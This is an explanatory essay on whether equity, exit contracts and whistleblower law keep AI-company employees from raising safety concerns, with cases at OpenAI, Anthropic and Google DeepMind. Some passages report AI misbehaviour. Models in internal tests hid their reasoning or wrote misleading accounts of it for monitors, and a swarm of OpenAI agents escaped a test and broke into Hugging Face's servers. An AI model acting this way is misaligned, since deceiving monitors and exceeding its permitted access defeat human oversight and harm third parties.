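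On June 4, 2024, 12 days after OpenAI's reversal, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to let staff warn about risks anonymously and without reprisal, and to support a culture of open criticism.

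Of the seven signatories AIWI names, including Kokotajlo, six had already left their companies, and Neel Nanda still worked at Google DeepMind. The cost formula predicts this pattern. The timing suggests that OpenAI's reversal made it easier to sign. But several senior people had just resigned and the exit contracts were in the news, and either could have prompted the letter even without the reversal.

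### The complaint to the securities regulator

In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's contracts. They followed up on July 1 with a letter to the SEC's chair, described in Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The complaint alleged that OpenAI had made employees give up their federal right to a whistleblower's reward, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024).

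The 2024 release gives the allegation some support. It let departing employees talk to agencies but had them waive "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. Another passage mentioned only money from OpenAI, and the SEC pays its own rewards, so OpenAI could argue that employees had not given those rewards up. But few employees would have worked that out in the week they had to sign.

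A company can violate SEC Rule 21F-17 just by imposing an agreement that would hinder employees from contacting the regulator, even if the agreement never silences anyone. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under this rule in its 2024 financial year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty.

It is unclear whether OpenAI ever faced such a case. The whistleblowers' lawyer said the SEC had responded to them, but reporters could not determine whether it had opened an investigation, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. In a letter to Altman on August 1, 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley asked for the revised contracts, a list of any SEC investigations, and the number of times employees had asked OpenAI for permission to make disclosures to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024).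 No public penalty or settlement appears to have followed by early December 2026. The SEC often closes investigations without announcing them, so the lack of a public penalty doesn't mean that it found nothing wrong.

### What other developers' contracts said

Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses, but employees had less to lose by refusing to sign. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged in the summer of 2024 that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied them to vested equity, was removing them, and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Employees who signed for severance pay gave up their right to criticise the company in return for extra money, whereas people leaving OpenAI did so to keep equity they already had.

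Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published their standard exit terms, so outsiders can't tell whether their former staff are free to criticise them. Outsiders couldn't tell in OpenAI's case either until Piper obtained its papers. Bullock and Arnold add that OpenAI's promise bound only OpenAI. The law that had allowed such a contract did not change, and any other developer could still propose one.

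### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By the next day, his post had over 115 million views. The headline of the Associated Press' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) refers to three years at the company, but Coxon told Mills he had been there for four months. The longer figure may include his time at OpenAI.

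He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, and gave this as a reason to believe him, since he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". If his grant followed the usual four-year schedule, he would have received an eighth of it by staying another two months. That would be $150,000 on a grant like the one Ines received when she joined.

On golden handcuffs, Coxon's case shows only that a vesting cliff two months away doesn't keep every employee from leaving. An employee who felt the same way but waited for the vesting date, then left quietly in November, would not have appeared in the news. And $150,000 is small next to the $10 million or more that up to 2,800 Anthropic employees each hold, by Cameron's figures. A colleague who had been there for three years would have found it much harder to give up her shares.

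Coxon also still owned equity in OpenAI, which may have made it easier for him to do without Anthropic's. That stake complicates his claim to have no financial interest. He would lose money if his warning frightened investors away from AI companies in general, but he might gain if it hurt only Anthropic, OpenAI's rival.

He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, although the headline on her article calls him a whistleblower. He worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. His resignation is therefore not an example of an employee discovering a hidden danger and having to choose between reporting it and keeping her shares. The interview also doesn't show whether he had first taken his worries to a manager.

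Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied in public that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger kept his job, and any shares he held didn't stop him from saying this. But Anthropic's leaders often warn about the dangers of AI themselves, so an employee there risks less by agreeing with a general warning than by revealing that a particular test went badly.

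Unlike Coxon, all six researchers in AIWI's named cases, who worked at Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Tesla and OpenAI, first raised their concerns inside the company. Jack Poulson spent about a month asking Google to explain its plans for a censored search engine in China before he resigned. AIWI chose its 22 cases, named and anonymous, from more than 70, so they can't show what most people who leave do.

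### Which laws protect AI staff

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for employees of private companies. They rely on separate laws for particular industries and on state laws, most of which protect people only when they report something illegal. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, the most important is section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the section covers reports of law-breaking made to the government or within the company, but not warnings about serious dangers that break no law.

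Newer laws go further. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Law | Whom it protects | Does lawful but dangerous conduct count? | Compensation for lost equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic | Not spelled out |
| New York's RAISE Act, with the state's general whistleblower law | Employees, former employees and contractors, under the general law | Yes, if the danger to public health or safety is "substantial and specific" | Possible, as lost pay |
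| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to AI | Workers, former workers, contractors and shareholders | Only if it defeats the purpose of EU rules | Possible, under each country's law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees, and contractors in one version | Yes, if the danger is "substantial and specific" | Unclear |

SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing covered employees for reporting a catastrophic risk to the authorities or inside the company. It also forbids contracts that prevent such reports. Sayidali and colleagues put the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Ines fears that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, which would probably meet that threshold. She would also count as a covered employee because her job is to test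 models, but an engineer on another team who happened to see the test schedule would not.

That engineer may have another claim to protection under section 1102.5, which protects any California employee who reports law-breaking. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so each promise in the framework adds to what staff can safely report. If the company's framework promised a full test before release, a four-day test might break the law.

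New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires safety frameworks and incident reports but appears to contain no whistleblower protection. Employees in New York can use the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, which already covers dangerous conduct even when it breaks no rule. A court can order compensation for lost wages, benefits and "other remuneration", which could well include shares.

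In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act from August 2026. A breach can include conduct that obeys the wording of the rules but defeats their purpose. Since the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, a badly shortened test could count as a breach. This law is the only one of the four that can protect an employee who goes to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. It would help staff in Dublin or Paris more than Ines, who probably couldn't use it to challenge a dismissal in San Francisco.

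### The proposed federal law

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect people who tell the government or their employer about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law has been broken. They would need only a reasonable belief that the danger existed. The bill would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let somebody steal a model. According to AIWI (2026), this would be the first federal protection written for people who work on advanced AI.

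Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided the case after 180 days, she could take it to federal court and ask for a jury, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from Princeton's CITP, explains that she could win her job back, twice her lost wages, and damages. Her employer could not make her sign these rights away.

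In June 2026, with the bill still in committee, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, contains its own version of these protections. Neither the amendment nor the draft appears to have become law by early December 2026.

Double back pay might not cover most of what Ines would lose. Courts normally subtract what a dismissed employee earns elsewhere. Suppose her salary is $400,000 and she finds a job at the same salary after three months. Her lost wages would be $100,000, or $200,000 when doubled, but she would have forfeited $2.0 million in unvested shares. If she got her old job back, her shares might start vesting again. Otherwise, most of her compensation would depend on whether a court counted the shares as pay or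 damages, and how it valued them.

Sayidali and colleagues worry that a court might refuse to count forfeited shares, because shares in a private company are hard to value. They propose adding one sentence that would explicitly make taking back equity a form of retaliation. Koch, one of the three, runs AIWI, which campaigns for a stronger bill, but the uncertainty is real. It matters less at Anthropic since its listing, because its shares now have a public price.

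### Too much protection or too little?

Companies worry, legitimately, that under such laws an employee with a grudge could give valuable technical secrets to a competitor and call it whistleblowing. Bullock and Arnold accept that a law could be too broad in this way, but reply that the federal bill protects only reports about specific dangers, made to the government or inside the company. They also argue that the bill would place very little burden on companies, since they would only have to refrain from punishing people.

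Because of those same limits, the bill would not cover much of what AI staff have said so far. It would not protect disclosures to the media, and Bullock and Arnold expect it would rarely cover fears about speculative future harm. Coxon's warning was public and about the future, so the bill would probably not have helped him if he had posted it while still at Anthropic and the company had dismissed him.

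Critics of SB 53 think it covers too few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who could use the law and weakened its safeguards. OnLabor calls the law a step in the right direction but prefers the federal bill, which covers more workers and more kinds of disclosure while protecting companies' legitimate interests. A high threshold for harm keeps ordinary disputes about product quality out of court. But before reporting a danger, an employee has to judge whether it could injure 50 people or only 30, and she may not be able to tell from only four days of test results.

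Sayidali and colleagues also object that the federal proposals help only after somebody has spoken up. They cite a report by Congress's audit office, which found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage people from reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable. The SEC's rule addresses this by punishing companies for writing such agreements. Sayidali and colleagues also want to protect outside researchers who test models without pay, since a developer can cut off their access if it dislikes what they find.

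Kokotajlo's case supports their first objection. OpenAI threatened his shares because he wouldn't promise to stay silent, before he had disclosed anything, so a law against punishing disclosures might not have applied. The bill would cancel contract terms that waive its protections, but those protections cover reports to the government and the employer, and OpenAI's release already allowed reports to the government. Kokotajlo refused to accept the ban on public criticism, which the bill might have left in force.

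Even an explicit rule on equity would not help most people who resign. If the company dismissed Ines for reporting the four-day test, she could claim that it had unlawfully taken her $2.0 million in unvested shares. But if she left because she could no longer bear to work there, she would forfeit those shares under the ordinary terms of her grant, and could recover them under these laws only if she showed that the company had driven her out.

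## Speaking up while still employed at an AI developer

Coxon and Kokotajlo quit their jobs before they criticised their employers in public. Ines still has her job, along with $2.0 million in unvested shares, colleagues she sees every day and access to the model that worries her. The closest available evidence on whether these things keep AI staff quiet is what people in her position say and whether they sign their names to it.

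### Surveys of AI workers

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported that 82% of AI workers had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity or vesting. If the 40% figure were reliable, it would be the most direct evidence so far that fear of losing equity keeps people at AI companies quiet.

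The numbers come from a survey on Movchan Agency's website. It is unclear how many people the firm asked, how it found them or where they worked. "AI workers" could mean researchers at OpenAI or people who set up chatbots for a retail chain. The question also covered worries about capability and accuracy, so it would count someone who let a colleague exaggerate a model's test scores. Because it asked only about people who kept quiet when speaking up felt risky, it left out those who did so out of loyalty or because they expected nothing to change.

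Even if the survey's 82% figure is accurate, it does not show that AI workers are unusually quiet. The figure for employees in general was 85% in the 2003 interviews by Milliken and colleagues, and most people who have worked for a few years have kept quiet about something. The survey is also too weak to support any conclusion about what share of AI workers keep quiet.

The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) is more informative about how employees come to stay silent. It describes in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers could easily name problems with their systems, such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, and many described safeguards they wanted but felt unable to introduce. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the research, said they worked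 in organizations "where raising concerns costs you professionally".

The engineers blamed deadlines, box-ticking compliance and rewards for speed over rigour. Pay that rewards speed can discourage reports even without golden handcuffs. Suppose Ines will get a $100,000 bonus if the model launches on time. If her complaint leads to a proper test, the launch slips and she loses the bonus, even if her manager thanks her. Unlike dismissal, this loss happens only if the report succeeds. Her complaint has a 30% chance of success, so the bonus adds $30,000 to the expected cost of an internal report, raising it from $145,000 to $175,000. That is more than the $150,000 the complaint is worth to her, so she keeps quiet.

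The Manchester study covered many kinds of employer, and interviews can't show how common these experiences are. Vlasceanu's group plans a larger survey to find out.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has designed a survey for the big developers with help from Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. According to AIWI, the survey is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what concerns they could raise, what stops them and how their companies handle reports. Including concerns as well as barriers should help distinguish employees who keep quiet about a concern from those who have nothing to report.

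AIWI has promised a report on the findings but does not intend to rank companies. The survey's anonymity will make the answers hard to check. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI plans to catch impostors by asking trivia that only insiders would know and by looking at how people move through the form. In the invitation, AIWI promises not to collect any metadata but also says it monitors "metadata on survey completion", which might put off nervous employees who notice. AIWI also campaigns for whistleblower protection, so its survey could attract people who have already run into trouble.

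### The letter that brought Altman back

The largest employee protest at any AI developer was about who ran the company and had little to do with safety. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He returned that week.

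OpenAI had been preparing a tender offer that valued it at about $86 billion, and employees stood to lose their chance to sell if the company collapsed. Speaking up was therefore, unusually, the financially safe course. Microsoft had also said it would match their pay, so they had a good alternative if the board refused. Rusbult and colleagues would have expected these employees to complain, since they had a lot invested and somewhere else to go. Hirschman's theory also fits, because the board had good reason to take seriously a threat to leave from almost every employee.

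Money can't fully explain why employees signed the letter. One signature among 700 hardly changed the odds of the sale going ahead, so each employee could have left it to the others to sign, as the theory of shared ownership would predict. But signing had almost no downside once most colleagues had done it, while not signing made a person stand out. Many staff also liked Altman or thought the board had explained itself badly. The letter alone isn't enough to distinguish between these motives.

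Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, was one of the few who didn't sign the letter. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, he agreed that the board should resign but objected that the letter did not also ask for an independent new board. OpenAI dismissed him the following April for what it called leaking. He said he had shared a planning document with outside researchers for comment, and that this was normal at the company. The blogger reports that several dozen former colleagues confirmed that such discussions were normal.

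The 2023 letter shows that owning shares can lead employees to confront their own board when doing so protects the value of those shares. Ines is in the opposite position, because what she wants would delay a product and might lower the share price.

### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to slow development deliberately.

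Many of the signatories were the people in charge, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, so the statement was not the mass dissent it appears to be. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed it, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Stan also points out that the signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down yet. They criticised no employer in the statement.

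A signature is weaker evidence of a person's views when their boss has signed too. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and half of them are seriously worried. That share is plausible, since *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The other numbers in the table are invented.

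| Leaders' position | Worried staff who sign | Other staff who sign | Share of signatories who are worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the statement | 150 of 500 | 125 of 500 | 55% |
| Oppose the statement | 50 of 500 | 5 of 500 | 91% |

The first petition gets five times as many signatures, but the people who sign it are hardly more worried than the rest of the staff. You can learn much more about each signer from the second.

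The 76 personal comments on the statement, about one for every 15 signatories, are better evidence than the signatures because their writers chose their own words. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Micah Carroll, who works on preparing OpenAI for misaligned models, feared that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with the pace of development. Both gave their names and employer. They described a race in which no company could safely stop alone, and neither said that OpenAI had handled a particular model badly.

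Employees of these companies can evidently say in public that AI is dangerous, even though they own shares. Investors have already heard the same from the chief executives, so one more researcher's comment is unlikely to lower the share price.

The statement may still make other reports easier. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI developer, said he signed partly because it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. In the 2003 interviews, most of the employees who had kept silent at work suspected that colleagues shared their concern, and a public list of names can confirm this. Ines could look up which of her colleagues had signed and talk to them first.

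### What the scarcest researchers can say

Curi thinks elite researchers speak freely because companies can't easily replace them, and bases this view partly on what they have achieved. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California.

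The researchers' influence on OpenAI's policy is hard to measure. A company spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said its policy positions depended on what it saw in its own technology. Growing political opposition to AI had also given executives their own reasons to accept some regulation. The researchers did, however, criticise the company in public and keep their jobs.

This fits poorly with the idea that wealth keeps people quiet, though the cost formula can account for it. A star researcher might have $50 million in unvested shares. If a rival would replace $45 million of them to recruit her, dismissal would cost her $5 million, or a tenth of the grant. Ines's best offer would replace none of her $2.0 million, so she would lose all of it. The star risks a much smaller share of her grant, and the company also has more to lose by dismissing her.

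The subject also matters. Employees can argue about a political donation without revealing a confidential test result. Researchers who use X to criticise their company's lobbying may be much less willing to tell a reporter that managers shortened a safety test, and Curi gives no examples of anyone telling a reporter something like that under their own name.

### Two dozen sources, few names

In November 2026, five days after Anthropic's listing, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed these models could be released safely. Its sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring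 them.

Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to keep their most advanced models for internal use or stop training new ones. Researchers feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees said their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

These are close to Ines's concerns, and some of the people who shared them with a journalist must have owned a lot of stock, so equity did not keep everyone from reporting externally. At Anthropic, about nine-tenths of staff holdings were still locked up.

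But Mills doesn't name the sources, including the one researcher she quotes at length. It is also unclear how many were current employees, since some of those who described the debates worked outside the two companies. Two dozen people would in any case be a tiny fraction of the two companies' staff, since Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees.

Anonymity makes an external report far cheaper than the $1.83 million Ines could expect to lose under her own name. Suppose that talking anonymously cut her chance of dismissal from 60% to 5%:

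> expected cost = 0.05 × $2.9m + 0.03 × $3.0m = $0.235m

She would give up $500,000 to have the test done properly, so she would talk if she thought the story had at least a 47% chance of making that happen. But an anonymous source is easier to dismiss. A company can answer a general account of staff worries with a general statement about its safety work.

In response, OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. Neither statement shows whether executives had played down a particular risk.

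The employees who spoke by name mostly agreed with their leaders. In September, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote on X that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", quoting an essay by Amodei, his chief executive.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were researchers, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. Later that week, people argued publicly about how the dismissals would affect everyone else.

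Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine what happened. Korbak was METR's technical contact inside the company, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

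| | What the researchers said | What OpenAI said |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Managers told him verbally that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which was his job | The dismissals followed an investigation into the handling of sensitive information |
| Wang | She had access to an executive's e-mail for recruiting, and IT had not acted on her request to remove it | It found a pattern of misconduct among the three, with several violations |
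| Balesni | Managers said he talked too much to outside safety organizations | The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" |

In a letter published on October 8, the three denied leaking concerns to a news site about how hard it was to monitor OpenAI's Astra model. They also feared that the company would use their dismissals to justify limiting METR's access. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face, and it has not said which documents or messages broke its rules.

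*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, which Koch (2026) wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, gives more of the researchers' side. Wang said she had opened an executive's e-mail by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni said he had been working with OpenAI's executives and board on a commitment by several companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable. All three authors are critics of OpenAI, and Koch runs AIWI, so they are not neutral, and most of the evidence in the dispute is private.

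In January 2026, OpenAI had also dismissed an executive who worked on safety policy for its products. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that she had opposed a plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called false. It said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether OpenAI punished anybody for raising a concern. A company may have to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if that person also cares about safety, but it may also use a rule about secrets to remove a critic. A dismissed employee will tend to suspect retaliation, while the company has a strong incentive to insist that it was enforcing the rule.

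The effect on colleagues depends more on which account they believe than on which is true. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the researchers' fear that the way the company talked about the dismissals had weakened its culture of open disagreement. Wang warned remaining staff that people who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Because OpenAI gave no details, even an employee who trusts the company can't be sure what to avoid.

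Employees who work with outside evaluators face the most uncertainty about what they may say. A conversation with an evaluator such as METR falls between a complaint to a manager and a tip to a newspaper. The company invites the evaluator in, but decides afterwards whether a conversation went too far.

A small increase in fear could stop Ines from complaining to her manager. She values making the complaint at $150,000 and puts the chance of dismissal at 5%. The table shows what happens if news of the dismissals raises that estimate, and what would happen if she had no unvested shares but the same $0.9 million pay premium.

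| Chance of dismissal after an internal report | Expected cost to Ines | Expected cost with no unvested shares |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $145,000 | $45,000 |
| 6% | $174,000 | $54,000 |
| 10% | $290,000 | $90,000 |

With her shares, Ines goes quiet at a 6% chance of dismissal. Without them, she would still complain at anything up to about 17%. Fear of dismissal and fear of losing equity therefore work together to keep staff silent, because the larger the grant, the more each dismissal they hear about discourages them from speaking up. This could happen without OpenAI intending it.

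### Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

Google DeepMind's staff have worried about lawsuits as well as dismissal. Their contracts contained a non-disparagement clause that still applied after they left, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* (November 2026). Employees had petitioned managers to remove it. Google said it did not plan to enforce the clause against former employees and had always encouraged open dialogue about safety. It had begun leaving the clause out of new contracts but had not changed the old ones.

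*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of employees joined a discussion group about the clause and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One employee, also speaking anonymously, told the *Post* that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

Unlike OpenAI's old exit contract, this clause applied from the day people joined, so it could affect what they said while they still worked there. The threat also didn't involve shares. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) profiles Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who said she had always been prepared for dismissal but that "being sued by Google is different". A dismissed engineer can partly replace her lost income, but a lawsuit could also take her savings, so even someone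 with no unvested shares might fear one.

Liguori objected to Google's cloud contract with Israel, which Google says is not aimed at sensitive military work. The dispute is about how customers use the technology, not a safety test, but her account describes what happened inside the company in unusual detail. She worked on a team that looked for socially useful applications of AI. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to ask her colleagues how they could do "AI for good" without discussing the contract. A senior manager refused her request to raise it at a team meeting. She then shared news articles in internal channels, and some were removed for breaking a rule against aggressive language.

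The team's mission gave her an argument for speaking up, which roughly fits Waytz and colleagues' idea of a "larger loyalty." It also kept her at Google for a time, because she saw value in arguing from the inside. She resigned in October 2026, after she and more than 600 colleagues failed to stop a separate agreement that let the American military use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose.

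That petition is stronger evidence of dissent than *Pacing the Frontier*, although it had about half as many signatures, because its signers opposed a deal that Google's leaders wanted. Fortune (2026) reported that members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind then voted on a bid to represent staff there, and 98% supported it. The vote included only union members, so it doesn't show how many of their colleagues agreed.

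Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, criticised the military agreement under his own name while he still worked there. He wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent it, according to Fortune (2026). Like Liguori, he tried to change the company from within before he resigned. He explained in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he could not stay "in good conscience" once he learned that Google's contract had weaker restrictions than OpenAI's.

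### Is it fear, gratitude or belief?

Employees might stay silent because they fear punishment, feel they owe the company something, or believe it is doing the right thing. Anonymity offers a rough way to tell these reasons apart. A journalist's promise not to name a source removes most of the danger of being fired. But an employee who felt indebted for years of good pay would still feel disloyal if no one found out, and one who trusted the company would see nothing to report.

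People who speak only on condition of anonymity probably do so out of fear. The table compares the main cases of current staff speaking up since 2023.

| What staff said | Did they give their names? | Did leaders agree? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI should bring Altman back (2023) | Yes | The board did not, but Altman and many executives did |
| Governments should prepare ways to slow AI (July 2026) | Yes | Yes, at OpenAI and Anthropic |
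| Google should not have made its military deal (Turner, 2026) | Yes | No |
| DeepMind's ban on criticism intimidates people (November 2026) | No | No, though Google promised not to enforce it on leavers |
| Executives may put profit before safety (November 2026) | No | No |

Apart from Turner, people in these cases gave their names when somebody powerful was on their side and stayed anonymous when they criticised management. The DeepMind petition is also evidence that something other than gratitude or belief in the mission keeps employees silent, since people silent for those reasons would have little cause to campaign for permission to criticise their employer.

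But this evidence comes only from people who wanted to speak. Someone who has persuaded herself that four days of testing was enough will not sign a petition against a gag clause or call a reporter. If 25 employees out of thousands talk to a journalist, fear may explain why they hid their names, but the others might have said nothing because they were afraid, content or unaware of the problem.

There is even less evidence that gratitude for perks keeps employees quiet. So far, AI staff have given some direct evidence that fear of punishment does, but almost none for gratitude. Nobody in these cases said that meals, leave or a pleasant office had made them feel obliged to keep quiet, though people may not notice such a feeling or may not want to admit it.

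### Belief inside Anthropic

Anthropic's staff often talk about danger, even though belief in a mission should be as likely to silence people there as anywhere. When Coxon resigned, several colleagues who still worked there publicly endorsed his concerns, according to Curi. Researchers also complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

In such a culture a general warning is hardly dissent, but an employee who said that managers had released a particular model too early would be questioning whether Anthropic was living up to its mission.

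Former staff told Nolan that growth has strained this culture. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team, wrote when he resigned in February 2026 that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He also wrote that people at the company faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He did not describe a specific safety failure.

Anthropic responds to such criticism by saying it has been open about the problem. Its spokesperson told Mills that "the hardest safety work is still ahead". This is probably sincere, but a company can also admit a problem and still not act on complaints about it. If Ines worked there and told her manager that the testing was inadequate, the manager could agree that all testing in the industry was inadequate, explain that a less careful rival would release its model anyway, and leave the four-day test unchanged, all without punishing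 her for speaking up.

Belief in the mission may therefore affect what Anthropic's employees think should follow a warning more than whether they give one. Someone who thinks the company must stay at the front of the field to make AI safer can honestly raise every concern about a model and still accept its release.

### Where an internal report goes

If Ines reports inside the company, its published rules affect who reads her complaint. In March 2024 OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. That October it published a policy on raising concerns, which confirmed that staff could make legally protected disclosures. Anthropic set out a narrower process in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes its safety commitments. Staff could anonymously report possible breaches of that policy to a designated officer.

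Anthropic's process would cover a complaint about a four-day test only if the test broke a commitment in the safety policy. A general hotline would accept one either way, but the complaint might not reach anyone with the technical knowledge to investigate it.

The officer at Anthropic was responsible for investigating reports and keeping the board informed. With the 2024 version, the company gave that job to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. A founder has the authority to delay a release and may care a great deal about safety, but he also has a large stake in the company. Complaints about the officer were to go to members of the board.

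Anthropic also promised to protect people from retaliation if they reported breaches. Such a promise can settle little by itself. In OpenAI's dispute with its three former researchers, both sides could accept that the company must not punish people for raising concerns and still disagree about whether it had done so.

A company could help by publishing how many safety concerns staff raised each year, how many it investigated, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who raised them still worked there twelve months later. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish these numbers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give monthly updates to anyone who reports anonymously and quarterly updates to company directors, but not to tell the public or the rest of the staff.

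Ines therefore has to guess how likely she is to be fired from the few cases that reach the news. If ten colleagues had complained about shortened tests, kept their jobs and got more time for testing, she would probably never hear about it.
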